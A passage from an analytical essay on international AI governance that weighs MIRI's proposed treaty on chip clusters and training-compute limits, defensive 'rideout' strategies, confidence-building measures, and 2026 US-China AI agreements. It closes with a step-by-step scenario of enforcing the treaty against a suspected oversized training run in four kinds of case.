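Small clusters of chips would also be hard to find. The MIRI team thinks clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the most difficulty below 100, a range that includes their own limit of 16. They reject voluntary registration because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject a rule that covers only new chips, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

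Better algorithms would make this harder every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, members would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and to less than one after three. At the newer central estimate of six times a year, the limit would fall below one chip in about 19 months. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to address this problem, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. A small team working secretly on a new method could still escape notice.

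Others might object that the draft is too weak because it lets countries keep their chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours, long before anyone had to acknowledge a query. Scher and colleagues think a breakout might take a decade or more if countries destroyed their chips and chip factories. They let countries keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, so the draft has to rely on inspectors and instruments inside the buildings.

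The treaty would also give governments new ways to abuse their power, since they would control the largest clusters and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous for freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is close, but others would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something they do not expect.

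The treaty would end the United States' lead in AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and deprive everybody of the benefits of better models, possibly for decades. The MIRI team answers that many experts put the risk of human extinction at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against far smaller dangers, for example in nuclear power. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be long enough. Their argument depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate, since somebody who thought the risk was one in 100,000 would have little reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

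### Preparing to live with a rival's AI

A government that cannot get such a treaty could prepare for its rivals' progress instead of trying to stop it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled military forces, without aiming to win the race or slow it down. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however it develops, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. The idea comes from measures that helped stabilise the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry.

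Better defences could make a preventive strike less attractive. In the earlier example, a government should strike only if it was at least 33% sure that a run was dangerous. If better defences halved the harm the run could do, and the downsides of a strike stayed the same, that threshold would rise to 67%. The United States could also start improving defences at once, without China's agreement.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, favour the attacker. Even where defenders eventually win, they may need time to catch up, and a superintelligence might invent weapons nobody had prepared for. Resilience also does least for people who mainly fear that a developer will lose control of its model.

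The two proposals also conflict over where to put the chips. The MIRI team wants them in a limited number of known places, partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary. A government that wanted its AI industry to survive an attack would probably spread its chips out and protect them, which would make the treaty harder to enforce.

### Confidence-building measures

Rivals can also agree to communicate without limiting anything. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make each side's behaviour easier to understand, so that neither starts a war by mistake. War on the Rocks (2026) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on ways to prevent naval incidents, and in 1987 they set up centres to exchange information about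 nuclear risks. President Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election.

Governments can easily abandon such measures. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, after invading Ukraine. But a state that suddenly drops its usual practice also warns its rivals.

Advance notice of large training runs could be especially useful. If the owners of 18 of the 20 innocent sites in the earlier example had announced and explained their runs beforehand, an alarm at an unannounced site would be correct about half the time, instead of 9% of the time. A cheat could also announce its run and lie about the purpose, so inspectors would still need to check some of the notices.

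Scher and colleagues include such measures in a possible path to their treaty. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after taking these steps. War on the Rocks is sceptical about the last step. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and great powers show little interest in another. They are also unlikely to limit a technology whose military value is so uncertain.

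### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have taken a few of these early steps. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

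In a speech on 10 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a vaguer account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

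The American broadcaster VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. But according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Trump, Xi and President Putin issued a joint written declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit, he had rejected any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports.

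War on the Rocks pointed out that the September arrangements had no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. As of early December, the two governments are not known to have published anything that changes that. The understanding on military operations concerns the use of AI, so a training run of any size would not violate it. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

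A government could still use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious training run or a dubious intelligence report, though the other side is not known to have promised an answer. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026.

### One suspected run in four cases

Suppose a treaty like the MIRI draft is in force, and members have agreed to respond to a suspected breach in five steps: a query, an inspection, a suspension of chip supplies, economic sanctions, and interdiction. On day 5 of a 29-day run, intelligence agencies find 100,000 H100s that appear to be training a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit. A member sends a query the same day.

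The suspected state has until day 10 to explain itself. If the Council then approves an inspection at once, inspectors can enter on day 11. If they need three days to reach a conclusion, the run is 48% complete by the time they report, and 15 days remain. Suspending chip supplies and imposing sanctions would work too slowly to stop it. Members would have to choose between interdiction and letting the run finish, unless the threat of those measures persuaded the owner to stop.

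They could avoid much of this pressure by requiring the owner to pause the run while they investigated. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, nine idle days on 100,000 chips would cost about $43 million, which members could reimburse if the owner was innocent. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, but its dispute procedure has no automatic pause.

The next table shows where each step would lose force in the four cases from the opening section.

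| Step | Nuclear great power | Smaller state | Company in a willing state | Hidden project in a third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A false denial costs little | The owner can stall for five days | The company must answer its regulator | Warns the owner |
| Inspection | The suspect can veto it | No veto, but the state can refuse entry | Works if the law allows it | Works if the host consents |
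| Chip suspension | Little left to suspend | Too late for this run | Rarely needed | The cloud operator can cut off access |
| Sanctions | Hurt both sides | Too late for this run | Not needed | May punish an innocent host |
| Interdiction | Could lead to nuclear war | Likely to work, and easy to abuse | Police close the site | Host's police, or an attack on the host |
| Who decides to move on | Each rival government alone | The United States and China, or one member | Regulator and courts | The host, then other members |

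If the suspect is China, the United States has already used much of its power over chip supplies. In November 2026 it allowed Chinese companies to buy nothing better than Nvidia's H200, and only with a licence. Bessent said they were ordering few H200s. Washington might achieve more by offering to relax these limits in return for an inspection than by threatening to tighten them. If the suspect is the United States, China cannot cut off the American supply of advanced chips without a confrontation over Taiwan.

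Since the Council would be deadlocked, each government would have to decide for itself whether to go further. It could threaten to leave the treaty and resume its own training. That threat is more believable than the threat of a missile strike, because a state that feared domination would probably want to leave and resume training anyway. But if the main danger is that somebody will lose control of an AI, a second unrestricted project would increase that danger.

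A smaller state that had joined the treaty could not veto an inspection. It could lock the inspectors out, but that would itself breach the treaty and strengthen the case against it. Suspending chip supplies and imposing sanctions would then mainly affect whether it could attempt another run. If it had never joined, it would have no duty under the treaty to answer questions or admit inspectors. In either case, members would have little to fear from retaliation, so they might be tempted to skip the milder steps and attack. Requiring both the United States and China to approve any strike beforehand would reduce that danger, but the MIRI draft has no such rule.

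A company in a country that supports the treaty is the easiest to stop. Under the draft, a government that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it, so inspectors with a court order could shut the site within a day or two. This fails if the country never passed the necessary law, or if its government protects the company for the sake of jobs or prestige. The other members would then have to treat the government as the violator.

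For a hidden project in a third country, members should probably change the order of the steps, because after an open query the owner could copy the weights abroad within minutes and continue on other chips. It would be better to approach the host government privately and have the cloud operator cut off the project's access to chips and storage as inspectors arrive. The host would make the main decisions, and the owner's government would have no veto over what happened at the site. If the host refused to help, members could threaten its own chip supply before they considered force. Closing the site would end the run there, but if the owner had already stored a checkpoint elsewhere, members would have to start again with a query to the next host.
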